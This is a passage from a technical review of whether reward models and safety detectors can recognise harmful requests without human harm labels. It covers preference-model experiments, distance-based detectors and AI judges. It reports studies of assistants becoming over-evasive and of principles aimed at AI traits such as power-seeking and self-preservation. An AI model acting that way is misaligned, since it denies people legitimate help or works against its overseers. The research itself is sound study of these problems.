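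The researchers trained three preference models from Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and measured how often each one agreed with people about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

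The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 98 of the 187 pairs (52%). Random choice would favour the harmful response in between 80 and 107 pairs in 95% of such tests, so the result is consistent with chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute it to harmful responses generally being more helpful than refusals. That is plausible, but if the model had consistently rewarded compliance, the figure should have been well above 50%. In this test, the model was useless for identifying the harmful response, while the model trained on harmlessness got only seven pairs wrong.

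The training data probably explains part of the difference from Anthropic's below-chance result. Siththaranjan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the type of prompt would not indicate whether the label was for helpfulness or harmlessness. Their helpfulness model therefore trained on many red-team prompts for which GPT-3.5 had chosen the more helpful response.

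GPT-3.5 was safety-trained, so it may sometimes have rated a refusal as more helpful than a harmful answer. That would weaken the link between compliance and a high score. Its labels were also noisy. When it applied the same standard as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time. Such noise pulls a preference model's accuracy towards 50%.

Relabelling could also explain why the harmlessness model scored 49.5% on helpfulness, while Anthropic's equivalent scored far below chance. The harmlessness model was trained on ordinary prompts for which GPT-3.5 had to choose the more harmful of two responses. When neither response is harmful, the choice is close to arbitrary, so the model was less likely to learn to prefer unhelpful responses.

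The test pairs were different too. The safe responses came from two commercial assistants and were probably more fluent than many of the safe responses in Anthropic's data, so a model trained on helpfulness was less likely to mark them down. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't set out to explain the 2022 result, and their experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Hidden context

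The model trained on both kinds of label still scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a label but isn't in the model's input. Here the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harm. The input contains only the request and two responses, so the model has to fit one score to both standards.

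With enough data on evenly sampled pairs, a preference model provably ranks responses by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

Suppose the possible responses to a harmful request are a full answer, an explained refusal and nonsense. Annotators judging helpfulness rank them in that order. Annotators judging harm put the full answer last and choose randomly between the other two. If half the labels are of each kind, the Borda counts are 0.5 for the full answer, 0.625 for the refusal and 0.375 for the nonsense, so the refusal comes first. If 70% of the labels are about helpfulness, the full answer rises to 0.7 and the refusal drops to 0.575. The full answer comes first whenever more than 60% of the labels are about helpfulness.

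Comparisons also don't record how much better one response is than another, so a small benefit can offset a serious harm. In an example adapted from one of their proofs, a refusal scores 0 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. One compliant response scores +3 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, and another scores +1 and −3. If half the labels are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, both responses beat the refusal half the time. The first is better than the refusal on average and the second is worse, but no amount of comparison data can reveal this.

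As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each response. A jailbroken response tends to get a wide range because it does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile) penalises this disagreement. In one version, the harmful response then ranked higher in 13.4% of pairs, down from 32.1%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

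The technique needs some labels that reflect harm, though it doesn't need a record of which standard each annotator used. In another version, the text of the request and response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the training labels were about helpfulness, compared with 53% when the researchers combined helpfulness and harm labels. With helpfulness labels alone, there is much less disagreement for the technique to detect.

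### Preference model pretraining

A preference model could learn something about harm from public data without any harm labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes preference model pretraining, in which a model trains on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before it trains on crowdworkers' choices. The Stack Exchange and Reddit comparisons come from readers' votes, and the Wikipedia comparisons come from editors undoing changes. Some of these comparisons may reflect harm, because readers often vote down abuse and editors remove vandalism.

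The mixture experiment suggests that preference model pretraining isn't enough for a model to recognise harm. Bai and colleagues pretrained their models this way before training them on crowdworkers' comparisons, and the models then trained only on helpfulness still scored far below chance on harm. The models may have learned little from the public comparisons used in pretraining about the kinds of harm that red-team workers provoked, or the helpfulness training may have overridden what they learned. Testing a model immediately after this pretraining would help to separate these explanations.

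### Models trained on helpfulness ratings

More encouraging evidence comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which presents an NVIDIA dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not for safety.

The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model from Llama 3 70B. It learns to predict the ratings, unlike the preference models above, which learn to predict which response is preferred. They then trained the same starting model on three other datasets and tested all four reward models on *RewardBench*, including its safety section.

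| Training data | What it contains | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings of responses, mostly to prompts from ChatGPT users | 92.8% |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Helpfulness and red-team comparisons | 81.2% |
| Open Assistant | Crowd-sourced conversations | 76.0% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings of responses to business tasks | 56.8% |

The model trained on HelpSteer2 did better than the one trained on Anthropic's data, which include tens of thousands of human harm labels. A larger NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 91.5%, so the result doesn't depend on one starting model. Wang and colleagues call the good safety performance unexpected and suggest it may come from "an implicit association between helpful responses and general safety".

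Safety training of the starting model is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers used the pretrained version of Llama 3 70B, which Meta had not yet trained as an assistant. The assistant version, used directly as a judge, scored only 69.2%. However, a 2024 model's pretraining text may include published conversations in which assistants refuse harmful requests. The pretraining text for the models in Anthropic's 2022 experiment would have contained far fewer of these.

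The responses that people rated are a more likely source of any ability to recognise harm. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their conversations with ChatGPT, and some users will have asked for something unsafe. About 94% of the responses came from models, nearly all of them already trained as assistants, some with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such models often decline unsafe requests, so the dataset probably contains refusals. The main text of the paper doesn't report how many there are or how people rated them. If annotators rated a sensible refusal above a harmful answer, they were judging harm as part of helpfulness, much as Anthropic's instructions had encouraged its own workers to do.

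Annotators also had instructions to flag unsafe content, including illegal activities and bias. A flag is a human harm label, even if the reward model never trains on it. Flagging could have influenced the data if the researchers removed flagged responses, or if looking for unsafe content led annotators to rate it lower. Human harm judgements may also have entered through the models that wrote the text. In multi-turn conversations, a model trained partly on Anthropic's 2022 dataset wrote the assistant's earlier replies.

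The older dataset's low score fits this explanation. That dataset, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), contains 37,000 samples rated for the same five qualities. But its prompts were all business tasks, such as summarising a document or extracting information from it, which rarely give an assistant a reason to refuse. Raters would have had few chances to show what they thought of harm.

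The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though. HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger and more varied models, and at least three annotators per response instead of one. Any of these changes could have contributed to the 36-point difference in safety accuracy.

The 56.8% is also consistent with Anthropic's below-chance result, because *RewardBench* includes both dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The compliant response is correct for the harmless requests, so a model that always rewarded compliance would get all of those right and all the dangerous ones wrong. Its overall score would depend on the proportion of each. Separate accuracies for dangerous and harmless requests would show whether the older model had learned anything about harm or simply favoured compliance.

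The 92.8% may also be slightly too high. To combine the five predicted ratings into one score for training assistants, Wang and colleagues weighted helpfulness by 0.65, correctness by 0.8 and coherence by 0.45, because these weights best separated the better and worse responses in *RewardBench*. If they also used these weights to calculate the reported accuracies, they tuned the scoring on the same data they tested it on. Tuning three weights is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 56.8% and 92.8%.

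*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a newer dataset of more than 40,000 human preference samples covering science, coding and several languages. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on *RM-Bench*, about ten points above the previous best result. That score combines safety with chat, mathematics and code, so it can't show whether these preferences taught the models to recognise harm. If the four subjects have equal weight, a model could average 82.4% with a safety accuracy as low as 30%.

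A direct test would remove every unsafe request and every refusal from HelpSteer2. Researchers could train the same pretrained model on the original and reduced datasets, matched for size, and report accuracy separately for dangerous requests and harmless lookalikes. If accuracy on dangerous requests stayed high, the model would be learning about harm from ratings of ordinary help, or those ratings would be bringing out what it had learned in pretraining. If accuracy fell below 50%, the original result would have depended on people's judgements of unsafe requests and refusals.

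## Can harmful requests be detected by their distance from ordinary requests?

A developer can build a filter for harmful requests without examples of harm if harmful requests differ enough from ordinary ones. Bai and colleagues tried this in 2022 by measuring how far red-team prompts were from Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. Their best detector had an AUROC of about 0.85, where chance is 0.5. Newer detectors of this kind score higher on some tests, but they miss many harmful requests that are worded like ordinary ones. They can also flag most of the harmless text from an unfamiliar source.

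### The distance score

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Bai and colleagues ran the helpfulness prompts through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and calculated the mean of each activation across the prompts, giving an average list, μ. They also calculated the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.

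To score a new prompt, they recorded its activations x at the same layer and calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the helpfulness prompts (strictly, the square of that distance):

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This measures distance relative to ordinary variation, so the same departure from the mean adds more to the score in directions where helpfulness prompts vary less.

The researchers got better results from a modified score, which they called the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts a second distance, calculated from a matrix Σ_diag that keeps the variance of each activation but ignores all relationships between activations:

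score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose a layer had two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation across ordinary prompts is 0.9, so when one is high, the other usually is too. For a prompt with activations (a, b), the first distance is (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19 and the second is a² + b².

| Activations | Full covariance | Diagonal only | Difference |
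|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.05 | 2 | −0.95 |
| (1, −1) | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| (3, 3) | 9.47 | 18 | −8.53 |

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but (1, −1) breaks the usual pattern and gets a much higher score. The point (3, 3) is extreme on both activations but follows the pattern, so its modified score is below 0, the mean's score. The modified score therefore picks out unusual combinations of activations and discounts values that are merely large. This may be why it worked better, since an activation can be large for many reasons unrelated to harm.

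### Ten harmful prompts

The modified score beat the standard one at every layer of every model. Larger models did better, and in the large models the middle layers did best. The highest AUROC, 0.85, came from the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, and the researchers needed harmful prompts to identify that combination. A developer with no harmful prompts could follow their advice about middle layers, but couldn't check that it held for a different model. The developer could also use ordinary prompts to set a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary requests, but couldn't measure how many harmful requests it would catch.

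Bai and colleagues then gave the detector ten harmful prompts, and the largest model's AUROC rose to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten harmful prompts, slightly higher than the AUROC of a model 4,000 times its size with none.

Those ten prompts are a small amount of harm labelling, because someone has to decide that they are harmful and the detector learns from that decision. When they used these prompts, the researchers also replaced the distance score with a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it to separate the helpfulness prompts from the harmful ones, copying the ten prompts until the two groups were the same size. The 0.94 is therefore a result for supervised learning with very few labels, and is little evidence of how well distance alone can work.

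### Unusual requests and harmful requests

The distance score measures how much a request differs from those in the helpfulness data, not whether it is harmful. It could be high for a harmless question in a language that is rare in that data, and low for a harmful request in everyday wording. Bai and colleagues made this clear by presenting the method as a way to reject "strange or harmful" requests and suggesting that it could also keep a coding assistant from answering questions on other subjects.

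The score also depends only on the request, so it can't show which of two responses is less harmful or distinguish a refusal from a set of instructions. At most, it could serve as the filter described in the previous section, picking out harmful requests so that a helpfulness score can be reversed on them.

The two groups of prompts also came from separate tasks, one for helpfulness and one for red-teaming. People trying to provoke an assistant may write differently even when a message is harmless, and a small number of prolific workers wrote most of the red-team conversations. Some of the 0.85 may therefore reflect writing style. A simple check would be to have the red-team workers write harmless requests and see how often the detector flags them.

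The method has the advantage of not depending on which harms the developer already knows about. A classifier trained on requests about weapons and fraud may miss a new kind of misuse, while a distance score could flag it because it is unlike ordinary requests. Bai and colleagues made this argument but conceded that the score was clearly less accurate on the harms in their data. The argument applies only partly to the version with ten harmful prompts, because that classifier learns from particular examples.

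### The full stop at the end

More recent work shows that a difference in writing style can easily be mistaken for a difference in harm. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) built a detector from only 200 harmless prompts. It finds the main direction in which their activations vary at the last token, then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activations. Harmful prompts had wider angles than ordinary ones in one family of models and narrower angles in another, so the detector treats both unusually wide and unusually narrow angles as suspicious.

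The detector separated harmful instructions from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964 across six versions of two small Qwen models from Alibaba. It separated the same harmful instructions from XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, with an AUROC of 1.000. It worked slightly better on the pretrained models than on the assistants made from them, which suggests that safety training may not be what makes harmful requests stand out.

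However, all the harmful instructions came from one collection, AdvBench, and their angles were five to nine times less varied than those of ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer thought this was most likely because the instructions shared a narrow sentence template.

A follow-up a month later, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), reports a simpler difference between the harmful and ordinary prompts. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only about 0.1% of the ordinary prompts had any final punctuation. A classifier using only final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. The first detector used the activations at the last token, which for a harmful prompt would normally have been the full stop.

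With final punctuation removed, the angle score and the other scores that used no harmful examples fell below 0.78 on all 12 models. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, they caught fewer than 5% of harmful ones. Punctuation may not account for the whole drop, because the follow-up also added harmful prompts from two other collections and combined activations from the whole prompt instead of using the last token. The 0.78 figure is, if anything, too high, because the follow-up used the test labels to choose whether a high or a low score should count as harmful.

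The activations did contain information about harm. With 100 labelled prompts of each kind, Llorente-Saguer found a direction that gave an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught about 80% of harmful prompts at the same 1% false-positive rate. It also worked on pretrained models. This direction was almost at right angles (82° on average) to the main direction in which harmless prompts vary, so knowing how harmless prompts differ did little to help find it. Mahalanobis distance takes every direction into account and might do better than the angle score, but neither paper tested it.

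### Harmful requests that look ordinary

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called T3 on a much wider range of material. T3 uses three separate models, rather than an assistant's activations, to convert each text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It then checks whether the new text falls among its nearest neighbours in a collection of about 40,000 safe prompts. They also tested relative Mahalanobis distance, the technique that inspired Anthropic's modified score, on numbers from one of the three models. The table gives AUROC, with a range for T3 because it has two versions.

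| Harmful material | T3 | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Six collections of toxic or hateful text | 0.92–0.99 | 0.56–0.65 |
| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 0.36 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 0.48 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 0.48 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 0.39 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 0.36 |

T3 is good at detecting abuse, which has a distinctive vocabulary. It does worse on the last four collections, where many harmful requests are plain questions or instructions. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts from BeaverTails, it would have to flag 78% to 88% of harmless requests. DuoGuard, a filter trained on harmful examples, scored 0.85 on the same collection. T3's much better result on AdvBench may be partly due to the same shared template and full stops.

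The relative Mahalanobis distance scored below 0.5 on all five collections of harmful requests, so these requests tended to look more typical than the safe ones. One possible reason is that a harmful request can still be a short, grammatical instruction, while real harmless requests can be long, messy or about obscure subjects. This result doesn't contradict the 0.85 from 2022, because Ganguly and colleagues used different data and a different source of numbers. But it does show that a distance score that works on one pair of datasets may not work on another.

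Some of T3's most impressive results are hard to interpret. It scored above 0.99 on prompts that violated policies about computer code, although its safe examples were general requests in English. According to the paper, the safe prompts used for comparison in the test came from the same general collection, so a detector could score very well by flagging any prompt about code. T3's results were also steady across more than 14 languages, but a detector that flagged all German text would also catch toxic German text. Testing T3 on harmless requests about code and harmless requests in German would show whether it was detecting harm or just unfamiliar topics and languages.

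*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by including the safe portions of its test collections among the ordinary examples. Standard Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.91 on five models with at least 8 billion parameters, averaged over harmful requests, hateful text and jailbreak attacks. But at a threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples, it caught only 41% to 64% of the unsafe ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 90% to 96%.

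Chen and colleagues also designed a more elaborate distance score. They re-expressed the activations as features, only a few of which are active for any one text. They then sorted the safe examples into clusters with similar features and measured how far each new example lay from the centre of the nearest cluster, using only the features that were active most often. This raised the average AUROC on the five larger models only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.904, and a version with more training reached 0.909.

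These results rely on human judgements about harm, even though the detector was trained only on safe data. Someone had to mark which examples in a collection such as BeaverTails were safe before the safe portion could be used. The detector also reads activations at the end of the model's response, and all the models had already been trained as assistants. If a model refused many of the harmful requests, the detector may partly have been recognising refusals, which the model had learned to give during safety training.

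### Harmless requests that look alarming or unfamiliar

The evidence on alarming but harmless requests is mixed. The perfect score on XSTest is unreliable because of the AdvBench full stops. T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 on OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe requests that assistants tend to refuse, but when set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, it also flagged 22% to 25% of safe ones. On XSTest, its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Llorente-Saguer's labelled direction did much better, with average AUROCs of at least 0.975 in distinguishing safe XSTest prompts from harmful prompts in three collections. Detectors can therefore use activations to distinguish alarming phrases from harmful requests, but so far they have done so reliably only with harm labels.

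Unfamiliar requests cause more problems for these detectors than alarming ones. Chen and colleagues set their clustered detector to flag 5% of familiar safe text, then ran it on harmless text from two new sources. These were a set of sentence-completion questions and Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had served as the standard for ordinary requests in 2022. The detector flagged between 12% and 92% of this text, depending on the model. When the researchers added the text to the test, the AUROC fell below 0.5 on three of the six models, meaning that the detector tended to rate harmful examples as less suspicious than harmless ones.

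Labelling a small share of the data largely fixed this. Unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text had gathered in different clusters, so the researchers could adjust the scores separately in each one. With labels for 1% of the unsafe text and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless text, the AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model, and false alarms on the new sources fell to about 4% or less. This still required at least 600 harm labels, because a single cluster in one model contained more than 60,000 unsafe examples. The harmless labels also came from the same two sources as the test, so a third unfamiliar source could bring the false alarms back. Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors to replace supervised ones.

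*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses distance only to identify unfamiliar prompts and doesn't assume that they are harmful. It calculates a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt, then takes the smaller of the two. A large value means that the prompt is unlike anything in the training data, safe or unsafe. The method needs harm labels to calculate the unsafe average.

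## Can a language model label harm from written principles?

Unlike a distance score, a language model can use a written principle to judge which of two responses is less harmful. In 2022, Anthropic replaced human harm labels with labels made this way. A detector trained on similar labels later beat one trained on people's choices, in a test limited to clear cases. The method works much better with large models than with small ones, and much of the evidence for it also reflects changes in what evaluators were told to reward.

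### From a principle to a soft label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had already trained on its own corrected responses. This assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 red-team prompts. A second model, the judge, then received a few worked examples of the task, followed by the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the two responses as options A and B, and the words "The answer is:". The judge was usually a pretrained model, which can only continue text, so this format let it judge harm by predicting what came next.

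The researchers then took the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to each option and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.5 for A and −1.5 for B. Then

P(A) = e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−1.5)) = 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.223) = 0.73

The judge assigned the other 17% of its probability to different continuations, which the rescaling ignores. The 0.73 is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that A won.

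Training a preference model on soft labels needs a small change to the usual loss. If p is the soft label for A, and P is the probability that the preference model gives to A, then

loss = −p × log(P) − (1 − p) × log(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P equals p. In the example, training pushes A's score towards 1.0 above B's, because a difference of 1.0 corresponds to 73%. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so even a doubtful choice drives the two scores further apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

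The 16 principles overlap heavily. Under most of them, the judge picks the response that is less harmful or more ethical in general terms, and under one it picks the response that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. To discourage overreaction, the researchers also included instructions in several principles to avoid responses that sound preachy or accusatory. They chose the wording informally, for research purposes. Drawing a new principle for each pair produced a more robust preference model than using one principle throughout, perhaps because a quirk in any one wording then affects only about a sixteenth of the labels.

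The final training set combined the 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so the judge supplied about 57% of the labels.

### Written-out reasoning and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought labelling, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing. They used a helpful-only model because it generally wrote better reasoning than a pretrained one. The prompt included several hand-written examples of the reasoning they wanted and ended with "Let's think step-by-step".

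The judge usually names the better option in its written reasoning. It then gives that option a probability near 100%, even when the decision was close, so the probability no longer measures uncertainty well. The researchers therefore clamped the labels, lowering any probability above 60% to 60% and raising any below 40% to 40%. The table shows the gap between the two scores that each label would produce.

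| Label for the better response | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 |

Clamping at 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and clamping at 40% and 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the assistant trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

Clamping doesn't recover the lost information, since an obvious case and a close one both end up at 60%. The 60% also isn't an estimate of how often the judge is right. A developer could recover some of the information by having the judge reason through each pair several times and averaging the results, because a judge that picks A in three out of five attempts is less certain than one that picks it every time. But this would multiply the computation needed for labelling.

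### Accuracy on the 438 comparisons

Bai and colleagues tested the judges on the 438 comparisons for which Anthropic's researchers had decided the right answers. The paper plots accuracy by model size but doesn't give exact figures. Larger judges did better, and reasoning substantially improved the accuracy of the larger ones. Averaging over five chains of reasoning gave a small further gain. The best judges approached the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the researchers expected judges larger than 52 billion parameters to be competitive with those models.

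The test mixes harmlessness with helpfulness and honesty, so it doesn't isolate skill at judging harm. It may also favour the judge slightly, because some of the newer questions penalise evasion, while the human labels used to train the preference models probably rewarded it. With 438 questions, a score of about 85% has a margin of error of roughly three points, so small gaps between models mean little.

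A simpler test, which dealt only with harm, used 254 conversations that both the red-team worker and an independent reviewer had rated at one end or the other of the harmfulness scale. Models trained without human feedback had to judge whether the assistant had behaved harmfully. The user was usually trying to provoke harm, so a model that reacted to the user's words instead of the assistant's behavior would often be wrong. Worked examples and written-out reasoning both raised accuracy significantly. By design, the test left out every conversation on which people might reasonably disagree.

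### Crowdworkers' ratings and the penalty for evasion

Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained with AI labels as more harmless than the one trained with human harm labels. When the AI labels were produced with chain-of-thought reasoning, the resulting assistant was slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful.

Better labels may explain only part of this result. The evaluators had instructions to prefer less evasive answers, but the human harm labels predated those instructions. The assistant trained on those labels was often evasive, so it lost comparisons in which neither response was harmful. It also started as a pretrained model, while the other assistant had already learned from its own corrected responses.

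Harmlessness results can depend heavily on how evasive answers are judged. In a later Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained one assistant entirely on AI feedback, with no helpfulness labels in its preference model, and it gradually became evasive. It was the most harmless of three assistants on an automated score that predicts how harmful a person would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4. But its harmlessness rating fell late in training when crowdworkers compared responses and counted evasion against it.

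The 2022 assistants trained on human labels and on AI labels both became less harmful during training, as measured by an automated score of the same kind. AI labels can therefore teach an assistant to avoid harm, but it is uncertain how much better they are than human labels. A fairer comparison would use human labels collected under the new instructions and train both assistants from the same starting model.

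### Labelling the same responses

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) came closer to this by keeping the responses fixed and changing the source of the labels. They took more than 40,000 pairs from the red-team part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. Both reward models and both assistants started from a much smaller version of PaLM 2. Because language models may favour a response for its position, the researchers gave PaLM 2 L each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

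The evaluators rated each response separately as harmless or harmful because many responses were too similar in safety to rank. The second column below gives the estimated rates if all three assistants' responses had the same average length.

| Assistant | Responses rated harmless | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64% | 64% |
| Trained with human labels | 76% | 78% |
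| Trained with AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The 12-point advantage of AI labels over human labels was statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much. But an assistant that declined every request could score 100% on this measure, so the ratings can't show whether the assistant trained on AI labels was better at recognising harm or just more cautious.

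When the researchers tested the two reward models on new human labels, the one trained on human labels matched them in 72.1% of pairs and the one trained on AI labels in 69.7%. The model trained on AI labels had still produced the more harmless assistant. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy on human labels does not fully predict how useful it is in training. The test also favoured the model trained on human labels, because its training and test labels came from the same source.

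Lee and colleagues also measured how often the judge itself agreed with the human harm labels under different prompts.

| Instructions to the judge | No worked examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69.4% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 70.6% | – | – |
| Detailed | 70.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 70.1% | 69.9% | 69.2% |

The choice of prompt made little difference. When the judge answered directly, worked examples helped by more than two points with the short instructions and by about one and a half with the detailed ones. Reasoning helped only when the instructions were short and there were no examples. Reasoning had a large benefit in the Anthropic experiment, but Anthropic's researchers carefully wrote and ranked the 438 comparisons in that test, whereas the labels here came from crowdworkers who often disagreed with the researchers.

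Noisy labels can also make a good judge look mediocre. If the human labels were right 75% of the time and the judge's errors were independent of theirs, agreement of 72.1% would mean the judge was right about 94% of the time. If the labels were right 80% of the time, that figure would be about 87%. Nobody has measured the true figures for these pairs, so the judge could be considerably better than its agreement rate suggests, or not much better.

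Lee and colleagues did use some human harm labels on the AI side, to pick from ten prompts the one whose labels best matched people's on a sample of a few thousand pairs. That choice passes on very little information compared with training on 40,000 labels, but a developer with no harm labels would have had to guess which prompt to use.

For summaries, the only task on which the researchers varied the judge's size, size affected agreement with people far more than the prompt did. Agreement fell from 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model to 62.7% for the smallest.

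### General and specific principles

A developer who writes principles has to decide whether to list particular harms or leave the judge to identify them. Kundu and colleagues first took the specific approach, choosing five traits that an assistant might express: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and an insistence on its own identity. They wrote four principles for each, and a pretrained judge with 175 billion parameters used them to label pairs of responses.

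They then wrote nine general principles, each a version of the question of which response is better for humanity. One version is which response would appeal to a person who deeply loves humanity. With three preference models, they could separate the effects of the principles from those of the prompts.

| Preference model | Principles | Prompts in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Specific | About the five traits |
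| B | General | The same as A |
| C | General | 97,706 prompts about a wider range of traits |

The test of ordinary harm used 500 comparisons for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful response. Model A did better than a preference model trained only on helpfulness labels, but clearly worse than one trained on both helpfulness and human harm labels. Changing only the principles, from A's to B's, raised accuracy, and C's wider range of prompts raised it again. At 175 billion parameters, C beat the preference model trained on human harm labels.

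This is strong evidence that a judge with written principles can replace human harm labels. Requiring four people to agree removes much of the noise in the test, and the training prompts for C concerned an AI's motives and character, not crime or abuse. But the paper shows the lead only in a graph. The test also contains only clear cases, so the result might be different on contested requests.

This is weaker evidence that general principles are better than specific ones, because the specific principles were about traits such as a desire for power and didn't instruct the judge to look for toxic language or advice on committing a crime. On those traits, the specific principles did slightly better. The general ones came close on some traits but did poorly on self-identity, where the preference models chose the safer answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest this is because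 an AI's sense of identity is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

The size of the preference model also mattered, even though the same 175-billion-parameter judge produced all the labels. With general principles, preference models of 52 billion parameters or fewer were fairly good at detecting ordinary harm but poor at detecting most of the traits. Good labels can therefore still produce a poor detector if the model trained on them is too small.

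The more direct comparison is between two assistants whose preference models both learned from 97,706 human helpfulness comparisons. The first assistant's preference model also learned from labels based on the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI*, which deal with ordinary harm, while the second's learned from labels based on the nine general principles. Crowdworkers found the second assistant about as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless.

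General principles leave more of the decision to the judge than specific ones do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) repeats a concern from Kundu and colleagues that a model will interpret "good for humanity" according to its training data. The labels could then favour views common in those data, and a developer might not notice until the assistant was in use. A judge can misread a specific principle too, but the developer at least knows what to check. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds are useful, and that specific principles give finer control over particular harms.

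### Rules as yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are much more specific than either set of Anthropic's principles. Mu and colleagues divided their policy into true-or-false propositions about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user's values". A judge estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers had noticed that language models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when applying a long policy all at once.

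The total score adds the results to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

total score = helpfulness score + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

Each φ is a probability from the judge, and each w is a weight. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the helpfulness model scores working code at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 1.2. The weights are +1 for refusing, −1 for criticising the user and −2 for containing forbidden content. If the judge assigns the refusal a 95% probability of refusing and a 5% probability of criticising the user, the refusal's total is 1.2 + 0.95 − 0.05 = 2.1. If the judge assigns the code a 90% probability of containing forbidden content, the code's total is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the refusal now ranks above the code.

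In the real system, Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy. Each type of response had only 18 to 23 features, so about 300 prompts per category were enough, and the fitting took a few minutes on a laptop.

The human harm labels in this method are the true-or-false marks that the researchers gave to 518 responses, which they used to tune the judge's prompts. On this set, the smallest judge averaged 43.8% accuracy, the two middle sizes 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, 93.6%. The 93.6% may be a little high, because the researchers had adjusted the questions using the same set. The method depends on a large judge, since the smallest was wrong more often than right.

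For a baseline, Mu and colleagues had experienced annotators rate four responses to each safety prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then evaluated the finished assistants without knowing which was which. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Source of safety training | No forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
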